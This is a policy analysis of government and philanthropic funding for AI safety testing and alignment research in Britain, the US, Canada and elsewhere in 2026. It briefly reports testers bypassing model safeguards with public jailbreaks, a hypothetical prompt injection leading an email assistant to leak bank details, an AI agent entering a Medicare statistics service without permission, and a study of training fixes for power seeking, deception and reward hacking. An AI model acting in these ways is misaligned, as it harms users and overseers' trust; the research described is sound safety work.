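In June 2026 Irving, AISI's chief scientist, launched a non-profit research organisation called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, were among the founders, along with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how models learn. More AISI staff joined them. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, California, and wants 40 to 80 staff within two years.

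Resolution's founders want stronger reasons to trust an AI system than good behaviour in tests. They plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments, and to use AI systems to do much of the research. They admit that every one of their approaches could fail. They chose not to join an AI company, partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles.

In July Coefficient Giving agreed to fund them. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the organisation needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety.

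The full amount is worth about £120 million, over four times the whole Alignment Project and almost exactly what the government promised AISI in October. Coefficient confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation. Two years earlier, in 2024, Coefficient spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight, according to Transformer's estimate. That was less than the $20 million with which AISI launched its fund.

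Private money on this scale lowers the marginal value of a public grant to an established theory group, which can now apply to richer and faster donors. Resolution expects the OpenAI Foundation and people who grow rich from Anthropic's stock market listing to become major donors too. It also says that the field struggles to use the money it has because experienced researchers are scarce, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. Resolution pays well above academic rates, and a public fund that tries to compete for the same people will mostly push up salaries.

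But that shortage is also an argument for public money, if the government spends it on training. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it worries about how this affects younger researchers. Universities routinely train such people, and the state already pays for much of that work. Doctoral and postdoctoral posts lasting several years would suit this much better than four-to-six-month grants.

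Public funding also guards against dependence on a few donors. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, and a change in its strategy could put dozens of researchers out of work. If the next wave of philanthropy comes from fortunes made at OpenAI and Anthropic, many of the people checking those companies' methods will owe their salaries to the companies' success. The Alignment Project would do more to offset this dependence if it took less money from the same companies, or at least published how much each backer gives.

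On balance, the Resolution grant weakens the case for public grants to senior theorists and strengthens the case for early-career posts and independent checks of companies' methods. It also makes it harder for government to keep its alignment expertise. AISI will probably have to replace the people it lost before it can run a second round with research sponsors of the same quality.

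## The United States: a small testing centre and scattered research money

The American government tests AI models through CAISI, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the leading developers are American, but CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget. Several federal agencies fund research on remedies, but none seems to have a budget line for alignment research.

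### What CAISI receives

The Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). That November the institute published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was more capable than its predecessor in every area tested, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks. The institute published a report on OpenAI's o1 in December.

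MeriTalk reported that the institute continued after the change of president in 2025 with a new name and a revised mission. The institute received $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop.

For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. This wording set no minimum for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's base budget at $11 million, slightly above the maximum, and the whole AI programme at $56 million. The extra $1 million for CAISI may come from the rest of NIST's AI money.

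NIST has also had trouble spending what it gets. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, partly from money left over from 2025. These figures cover the whole AI programme, and 2025 was unusual because the new administration had frozen federal hiring. Still, they suggest that a sudden large increase for CAISI could sit unspent for a while.

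### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than half, to $854 million. It requested an increase for only one NIST programme, AI, from $56 million to $73 million. CAISI would get nearly all of the new money, and its budget would grow from $11 million to $27 million.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST officials, shows CAISI's funding rising to a slightly higher figure, $28 million. The difference is probably an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million for the whole AI programme, which the slides seem to count as CAISI funding.

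Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST wants to fill 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists, paid about $144,000 to $169,000 each, and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Only $0.8 million of the increase, about 5%, would go on grants, so very little could reach outside researchers working on remedies unless NIST used its research contracts to fund them.

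NIST also said in advance how much testing it expected the money to produce, which governments rarely do. With the increase, it would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and the difference would grow to seven reports a year by 2029. Each additional report would therefore cost $4 million in the first year and about $2.3 million by 2029. These figures overstate the cost, since the same staff would also build tools and do classified work that never appears in a report.

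### Where the House and Senate bills stand

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than the president requested. Gates and Szakal's summary of the bill has no separate figure for CAISI.

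The Senate was much slower. On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft text in preparation for a committee vote. Its summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among several fields the money should support, but doesn't give an amount for CAISI either.

As of mid-November, the two chambers therefore still had to agree on a final bill. President Trump did not sign last year's until 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The House has since passed a stopgap bill that averted a shutdown in October. Such bills normally keep agencies at the previous year's funding level, which would leave CAISI with about $10 million until Congress passes a final bill.

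### Who asked for more money, and why

Twenty-six organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee on 21 April to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, was the first signatory. The others included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Carnegie Mellon University, the research group EleutherAI, the software company Workday and a software industry association.

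The letter from ARI (2026) and the others asked Congress to raise funding, without suggesting an amount, and gave three main reasons. NIST already has expertise in measurement and a reputation for impartiality. Reliable tests would build public trust and so help American companies sell AI. The country also needs technical standards and objective test methods before it can have an effective federal framework for governing AI, which is a version of the argument that testing makes regulation easier. Most of these reasons were about measurement, but the request was broader, since the letter listed interpretability alongside testing and security.

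OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for their inspectors, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons to do so. A better staffed centre could shorten delays like the one to GPT-5.6 in June. Companies may also prefer one voluntary federal tester to different rules in several states.

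The highest figure came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who has been trying to make the centre permanent since 2024. He told a hearing in July that it would need "closer to $100 million a year", which is more than AISI's £60 million (about $78 million). In June he had admitted that nobody could yet know the right amount.

Obernolte argued that CAISI has too many duties for its budget, which seems right. In June alone, it was involved in the government's response to Fable 5, and Trump's executive order that month created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. With a $10 million budget that also covers contractors and rented computing, CAISI can't have many people free to check a new model within 30 days. Of the testing budgets discussed so far, CAISI's and the European Commission's are among the easiest to justify increasing.

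### Federal money for remedies

The clearest American counterpart to Britain's Alignment Project was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, launched it in 2023, two years before the British project began. The programme offered about $20 million over two years for research on building AI systems that stay safe when conditions change, and applicants had to explain how they would show that their methods worked. Coefficient Giving paid for part of it.

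The programme spent about $10 million a year, as much as the testing institute's budget at the time. The government's share was smaller. If Coefficient paid a quarter, for example, NSF spent about $7.5 million a year. For a short time, the United States may have split its small AI safety budget almost evenly between testing and safety research, although two agencies decided separately and probably nobody intended the split.

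The White House called for more research of this kind in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it risky to use AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness (how well a system withstands attacks and unfamiliar situations). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with help from CAISI and NSF. The plan did not set a budget for it.

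Little sign of that programme has appeared in the civilian budget since then. NIST's 2027 budget request cites the Action Plan, but to justify more testing and the worldwide adoption of American AI. In its report, the House committee tells NSF to prioritise research on AI and quantum computing, and encourages it to study AI's effects on society, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences, sees this as part of a trend from basic science towards commercial uses. None of the report language that COSSA quotes mentions alignment or control.

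DARPA may have started projects that are missing from these documents. Military research programmes often combine safety with performance, so the safety work would be hard to count even with a full list of projects.

The bigger problem is NSF's budget, which the president asked Congress to cut from $8.75 billion to $4.0 billion. The House committee chose $7.0 billion, and the Senate draft has $8.8 billion. If NSF loses half its money, it is unlikely to start a new programme on alignment, whatever the Action Plan recommends. The White House has asked for more AI testing while proposing deep cuts to the agency best placed to fund university research on remedies.

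If Congress protects NSF's budget, NSF could fund alignment research with a small share of it. NSF's main research account received about $7.2 billion in 2026. Half a percent of that is $36 million a year, more than three times what CAISI gets and about as much as the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

Congress also gave NSF $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that provides academics with computing and data. Obernolte wants to make it permanent so that companies are not the only ones who can do advanced AI research. It would be misleading to count the $30 million as safety money, because the pilot supports AI researchers in general, not just those who work on alignment.

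### An estimate of the American split

The estimate below applies the three-way counting rule to civilian spending in fiscal 2026. It depends on two assumptions.

NIST spends $45 million on AI outside CAISI. It describes its AI work as making measurements of performance, reliability and security more consistent through guidelines, benchmarks and standards. Most of that is measurement, but some guidelines are about how companies can reduce risks. The estimate therefore counts three quarters of the money as measurement and the rest as "both".

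Neither COSSA nor Federal Budget IQ mentions new money for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, but NSF may support similar projects through its ordinary grants. The estimate therefore allows for between zero and $10 million from NSF, where the upper figure is the programme's earlier annual rate.

| Item | Measurement ($m) | Remedies ($m) | Both ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 10.0 | – | – |
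| Other AI work at NIST | 33.8 | – | 11.3 |
| NSF grants for safer AI systems | – | 0 to 10.0 | – |
| Total | 43.8 | 0 to 10.0 | 11.3 |

If NSF spends nothing on remedies and none of the mixed money goes to them, their share is zero. If NSF spends $10 million on remedies and all the mixed money goes to them, their share is 33% (21.3 / 65). The equivalent range for AISI was 19% to 52%, and Britain also has the ARIA programme. The United States therefore probably spends both a smaller sum and a smaller share of its civilian money on remedies than Britain does.

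The percentages make this comparison look more certain than it is. Some of NIST's work on standards has more to do with selling AI than with making it safe. If NIST's $45 million is excluded, only CAISI's $10 million and NSF's unknown amount remain, and the share going to remedies could be anywhere from zero to half. A large DARPA programme could also change the result completely.

The president's request would shift spending further towards measurement. If Congress gave CAISI $27 million and NSF cut its safety grants in line with the rest of its budget, the highest possible share for remedies would fall from 33% to about 21%. This is no reason to refuse CAISI the money, because its budget is so small that spending on both measurement and remedies could grow several times over and still be less than the cost of one of NSF's larger research centres or telescopes.

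### A testing centre that stopped publishing

CAISI's experience in 2026 is a good test of the claim that a public testing body gives government action a legitimate basis. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt probably began that summer, because CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI dates from July and Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

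CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. That is presumably Arvind Raman. The Senate confirmed Raman, an engineer, as head of NIST in May, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

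CAISI then got its third name in three years. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name did not change what the centre can test, but it leaves the centre worse off, because its value depends on a reputation for technical neutrality and its name now follows the president's choice of words.

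The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will make political decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public interest.

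Others think that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence, and possibly more money. This is plausible, because a small centre inside a standards agency can easily be ignored, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it the same day.

Both readings could be correct. The White House can use a secret test result to put pressure on a company, so a closer relationship with CAISI may well increase the government's leverage. But the public cannot tell whether a restriction was justified, or whether the government ignored a bad result, unless CAISI publishes its findings. The halt to publication therefore harms legitimacy more than the new reporting line does. Publication also stopped before the reporting line changed, so the change may not have caused the halt.

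There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but nobody outside the government could currently detect it if someone had. In 2024, readers could compare the institute's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other researchers' findings. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISI now tests AI models but does not share its data with the public or set national standards.

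CAISI's prominence has not yet brought the promised benefits. The request to raise its budget to $27 million was made in April, long before the reported change, and in November the centre still received $10 million a year. Trump has asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but has not explained how the government will check that they comply. An obvious way would be for CAISI to publish its results.

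This is evidence against the strongest version of the legitimacy argument, in which creating a testing institute is enough. It is weaker evidence against testing in general, because the government could publish a short summary of each test, with dangerous details removed, at almost no cost. NIST has set a target of at least four published reports in 2027, and whether it meets that target will show whether the government intends to publish such summaries.

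### The bill to make the centre permanent

No law establishes CAISI, so the administration can easily rename it and change its mission. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill, would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

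The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money but does not provide any, so the appropriations committees would still decide the amount each year. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

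Pay rules would also limit the centre's growth. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text put to the committee, would let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 technical experts more than normal government salaries. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap too, but again withdrew it. Fifteen well-paid specialists would be a big improvement for CAISI at its present size, but too few for a centre with $100 million.

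The text would do less for legitimacy than a permanent legal basis suggests:

- Developers would still choose whether to let the centre test their models.
- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.
- The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent.
- No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.
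- The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

Of these, the ban on using companies' information for regulation weakens the case for testing most, because governments could not base rules on the tests from which the centre learns most. The ban is presumably meant to persuade companies to cooperate, since they have little reason to volunteer evidence that a regulator could use against them. It would be unnecessary if Congress later made testing compulsory.

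The bill would also require the centre's publications to go through NIST's normal internal review where practicable, which would make political editing harder to hide. The Commerce Department would have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget and goals. The director could send findings directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would give CAISI the access that supporters of the new arrangement want, but openly and by law. But the bill does not protect the director from being fired after a few days, and the whole section would expire after five years.

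The bill mostly covers measurement, with some work on remedies. The director would evaluate and improve protections against jailbreaks, tampering and model theft, so that work counts as "both". The House Science Committee also adopted two amendments that provide no extra money. One adds research on interpretability, and the other directs the centre to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

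Congress may yet deal with the centre in a larger package. A separate bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also has a section on CAISI, according to the text from his office. Obernolte is working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would make the centre permanent but override many state AI laws. The draft includes provisions on the safety of frontier models, and its effect would depend largely on how strong they are. If Congress replaced the reporting duties in California and New York with voluntary tests whose results the centre need not publish, the public would know less about AI risks than it does now, even with a bigger federal testing budget.

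## Canada and other small institutes

Canada, Australia and Singapore each give their AI safety institute less than the United States gives CAISI, and none of them could test every leading model. A country in this position can specialise in a few kinds of test, share the work with other institutes, or pay for research instead. Canada has gone furthest towards funding research, and in September 2026 it promised one non-profit three times the founding budget of Canada's own institute.

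### What a small budget can buy

The Canadian institute started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Australia's institute has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025-26 and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the budget of Singapore's institute at about A$11 million a year.

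| Institute | Average per year | In pounds | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million | £60 million | Testing, with some work on remedies |
| Singapore | A$11 million | £5.7 million | Tests in several languages, with Britain |
| Canada | C$10 million | £5.5 million | Research grants and government projects |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | £3.9 million | Technical assessments and international work |

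Together the three smaller institutes have about £15 million a year, a quarter of AISI's budget. The conversions use C$1.82 and A$1.92 to the pound.

Canada could afford nine technical employees at AISI's cost of about £600,000 each. Its whole budget would pay for two or three additional reports a year at NIST's cost of $2.3 million to $4 million each.

### How the Canadian institute spends its money

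The institute is part of the federal industry department and funds two streams of research. The larger one goes through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which pays researchers for projects they propose themselves. CIFAR's agreement is worth C$27 million and runs from November 2024 to March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*.

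That leaves C$23 million for the institute's own office and for projects that the government directs and the National Research Council carries out. There seems to be no published figure for either. The institute had started 13 of these projects when the department wrote its *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. They cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models, so they include both measurement and remedies.

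CIFAR publishes much more about its grants. By the end of March 2026 it had announced 24 projects:

- ten one-year grants of C$100,000, described by Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*
- two larger projects at C$700,000 each over two years, from Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*
- four grants of C$165,000 through the Alignment Project, from Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*
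- eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, which share just over C$1 million, from Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

Two of the Alignment Project grants show how the three-way counting rule works. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta studies failures so rare that ordinary tests never catch them. Statisticians have better tools for rare events, such as dividing the failure into stages.

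An AI email assistant might leak bank details only if it treats a hidden instruction as a real request, drafts the reply, and then ignores its own warning. If each stage occurs in 1 of every 100 cases that reach it, the assistant leaks the details once in a million emails. A tester could run 10,000 trials of each stage, starting from saved cases that had reached it, and would see each stage occur about 100 times. From these 30,000 trials, the tester could estimate the leak rate to within about a third, while 30,000 ordinary test emails would probably show no leak. The method works only if the tester can identify the stages. Jiang's project is meant to produce a way to measure AI systems, so it counts as measurement even though an alignment fund pays for it.

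Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, to study groups of AI agents that work together. The goal is to prove that certain kinds of bad behaviour will stay within limits and to build tools that help developers keep control. This work counts as a remedy because it is a method for lowering a risk.

The table applies the rule to all 24 projects, using CIFAR's descriptions. It assumes that the eight social-science projects share exactly C$1 million equally.

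| CIFAR grants | Measurement (C$ thousand) | Remedies (C$ thousand) | Both (C$ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten one-year grants | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Two larger projects | – | 700 | 700 |
| Four Alignment Project grants | 330 | 165 | 165 |
| Eight social-science projects | 375 | 500 | 125 |
| Total | 905 | 1,865 | 1,290 |

Remedies therefore receive between 46% (1,865 / 4,060) and 78% (3,155 / 4,060) of the money. This estimate is higher than the 19% to 52% for AISI, and more reliable, because CIFAR publishes each project's purpose.

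Some of the classifications are debatable. The largest remedy is a C$700,000 tool to help courts spot fake evidence made with AI, which does not change the AI systems themselves. Without it, the range is 35% to 73%. Counting all four Alignment Project grants as remedies, because that is the fund's purpose, would raise the range to between 58% and 86%.

Spending a high share on remedies also doesn't mean that Canada does a lot of alignment research. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that CIFAR's programme began with known and emerging risks and left the possible threat to human survival for later. The programme's grants cover disinformation, bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, and chatbots that fake empathy with patients.

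CIFAR has also been slow to award the money. It took almost a third of the agreement's term to announce the 24 projects, which total about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the C$27 million. Some of the rest will pay for running the programme.

### What Canada got from the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the institute would contribute C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR. That is about 2% of the £27 million fund.

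The four Canadian grants cost C$660,000 for their first year, and CIFAR may extend them for a second. The remaining C$340,000 would pay for two of the four extensions. Canada is in effect paying its own researchers, who also get computing and expert support through the fund that CIFAR would have struggled to provide alone. Joining the fund is a cheap way for a small country to pay for research because AISI had already built the selection process.

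### LawZero and the Canadian total

Canada's largest payment for AI safety goes outside the institute, to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montréal. The federal government promised LawZero C$150 million in September 2026, and Germany added €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). LawZero (2026) gives the total as "up to" C$300 million, so part of it may depend on conditions.

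LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that would monitor AI agents and act as a guardrail. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure computing in Canada. All of this counts as spending on remedies.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises the institute another C$50 million to track risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The government has not published how the money is split between testing and research, so this report counts it under "both".

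Canada's commitments total C$250 million: C$50 million from 2024, C$50 million from the strategy and C$150 million for LawZero. If CIFAR divides the rest of its C$27 million in the same way as its first grants, at least C$12 million of the C$27 million will go to remedies. LawZero's C$150 million raises that minimum to C$162 million, or 65% of Canada's total. If LawZero received only half of its funding, the minimum would still be about 50% of the smaller total. No other country examined so far has such a high minimum, and almost all of it comes from the decision to fund LawZero.

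That decision is also risky. LawZero is to get about 37 times as much as CIFAR's first 24 projects combined, so if Scientist AI doesn't work, most of Canada's remedy money will have gone into one failed approach. But a serious attempt to build a new kind of AI system needs a lot of computing, which 1,500 separate grants of C$100,000 could not pay for.

Canada also had a reason besides safety for the choice. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". Canada has good reason to spend on research because it has Bengio and three national AI institutes, so countries without them should be wary of copying its split.

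### Australia and Singapore

Australia chose a broader range of work with less money. Its institute does technical assessments, works with other governments and publishes research. The Australian Government (2025) said this would strengthen public confidence in AI and in the institutions that govern it. The institute also joined the Alignment Project. According to AAP's *AI on a budget*, it had only A$3.5 million for one financial year (probably 2025-26), and independent senator David Pocock asked why it got so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts.

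Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, argued for more testing money in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She wrote that Britain's institute gets 16 times as much funding as Australia's and "as a result" was able to test Anthropic's Mythos before release, an opportunity Australia did not have. She suggested spending up to A$100 million a year, according to QOSHE's reprint of the article (2026).

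Money and access are less closely linked than Chaney suggests. Five months later AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1, although its budget was still about 15 times Australia's. A$100 million a year would let Australia hire good testers, but Anthropic and the White House would still decide what they could test.

In November the Australian government announced a safety regulator and plans to make developers report incidents and have outsiders evaluate their models, after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics service without permission in June, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The regulator would be able to penalise companies (Business Standard, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026). If developers have to pay for the evaluations, Australia would need only enough testers to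 judge the evaluations. However, a developer might withhold its newest model from Australia because the market is fairly small.

Singapore has specialised in testing in languages other than English, and with Britain it leads the international network of institutes' tests of this kind. There seems to be no official explanation for this choice, but it is sensible because Singapore has four official languages and American developers have little reason to test all of them thoroughly.

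### What joint tests have achieved

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has ten members. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) said that Canada would share its findings through joint projects "to multiply our impact". For example, if each member prepared tests in three languages that no other member covered, and shared them, all ten would have tests in 30 languages. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

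At the Paris summit in February 2025, the members published results from joint tests and an inventory of risk assessment tools. In July 2025 Canada and Australia, which lead the work on AI-generated content, published a research agenda. These are useful to people who run tests, but there seems to be no public case of a developer changing or delaying a model because of a test by the network. The joint test with the most obvious use for policy was of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and only AISI and the American CAISI ran it.

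Even close allies do not yet routinely coordinate testing. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, they promised regular exchanges on methods but only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). In the same statement, they describe the partnership as combining Canada's strengths in research with Britain's expertise in testing. That is close to an official division of labour, although part of Canada's new C$50 million is for evaluations.

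### Leaving the testing to larger countries

Small states could go further and leave frontier testing entirely to Britain, the United States and the EU. The main argument is that a model is the same in Ottawa as in London, so a second good test for the same danger adds little. Research projects overlap less. If each project independently had a 5% chance of producing a useful method, ten projects would have a 40% chance of at least one success and 20 would have a 64% chance. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an eleventh research team can be worth more than an eleventh testing team.

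A purely selfish government could also wait for others to publish alignment methods. The argument is therefore persuasive only to governments that care about how small states can do the most good for everyone.

The argument for national testing is that a state without its own testers has to trust foreign findings. In 2026 it might not have had any to trust, because the American centre stopped publishing and Britain usually doesn't disclose which models it has tested. Canada has some protection because it will get sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but Singapore is not a member. Foreign testers also have their own priorities, and are unlikely to check whether an agent can get into an Australian health service or whether safeguards work in Telugu.

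This reply justifies only a small team, though, rather than a copy of AISI. NIST offers its evaluation scientists up to about £130,000 a year. Ten people at that salary would cost £1.3 million, or perhaps £2.6 million with computing and offices. That is still about half of the Canadian institute's founding budget and two thirds of Australia's, so either institute would have to give up a lot of other work to pay for it.

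Such a team could read foreign reports critically, test the models that local hospitals and ministries use, and repeat some of the published tests on models that anyone can download or pay to use. Suppose a foreign institute publishes ten results a year, one of them wrong, and the team repeats three at random. The team would have a 30% chance of finding the error in one year and an 83% chance of finding at least one error in five years. It could not repeat tests on unreleased models, where early warning matters most.

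To repeat a test, an institute also needs a report that describes it properly. In July 2026 the Canadian institute published guidance on what evaluators should disclose, in the first blog post listed on the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. If the network required such disclosure for joint testing, its smaller members could check the larger members' tests at very little cost.

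## Automated alignment research in 2026 and its need for measurements

In 2026 AI systems began to do some alignment research by themselves, for a few dollars an hour. They do best when a program can score the results, because they can then try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores highest. For alignment failures that a program can measure, good tests may now be scarcer than ideas for passing them, so a government might get more fixes by funding tests than by funding work on the fixes directly.

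Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an early example in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. A score of 1.0 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. That cost is less than a third of the smallest grant the Alignment Project offers.

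### Ten failures and how the agents tried to fix them

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten common failures, using five small open-weight models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
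| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | Olmo-3-7B |
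| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, a group of agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and showed all five agents the result. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data.

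For each failure, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If the untrained model behaved properly in 40% of cases and the trained one in 70%, the method closed half the gap. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Results of 0.8 and 0.2 gave 0.4, but 0.8 and zero gave zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

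The agents raised the scores on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also scored higher than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, the trained models also behaved better under Petri, an open-source tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

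Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version then scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was trying to raise the Petri score and the audit covered only the ten failures.

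### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

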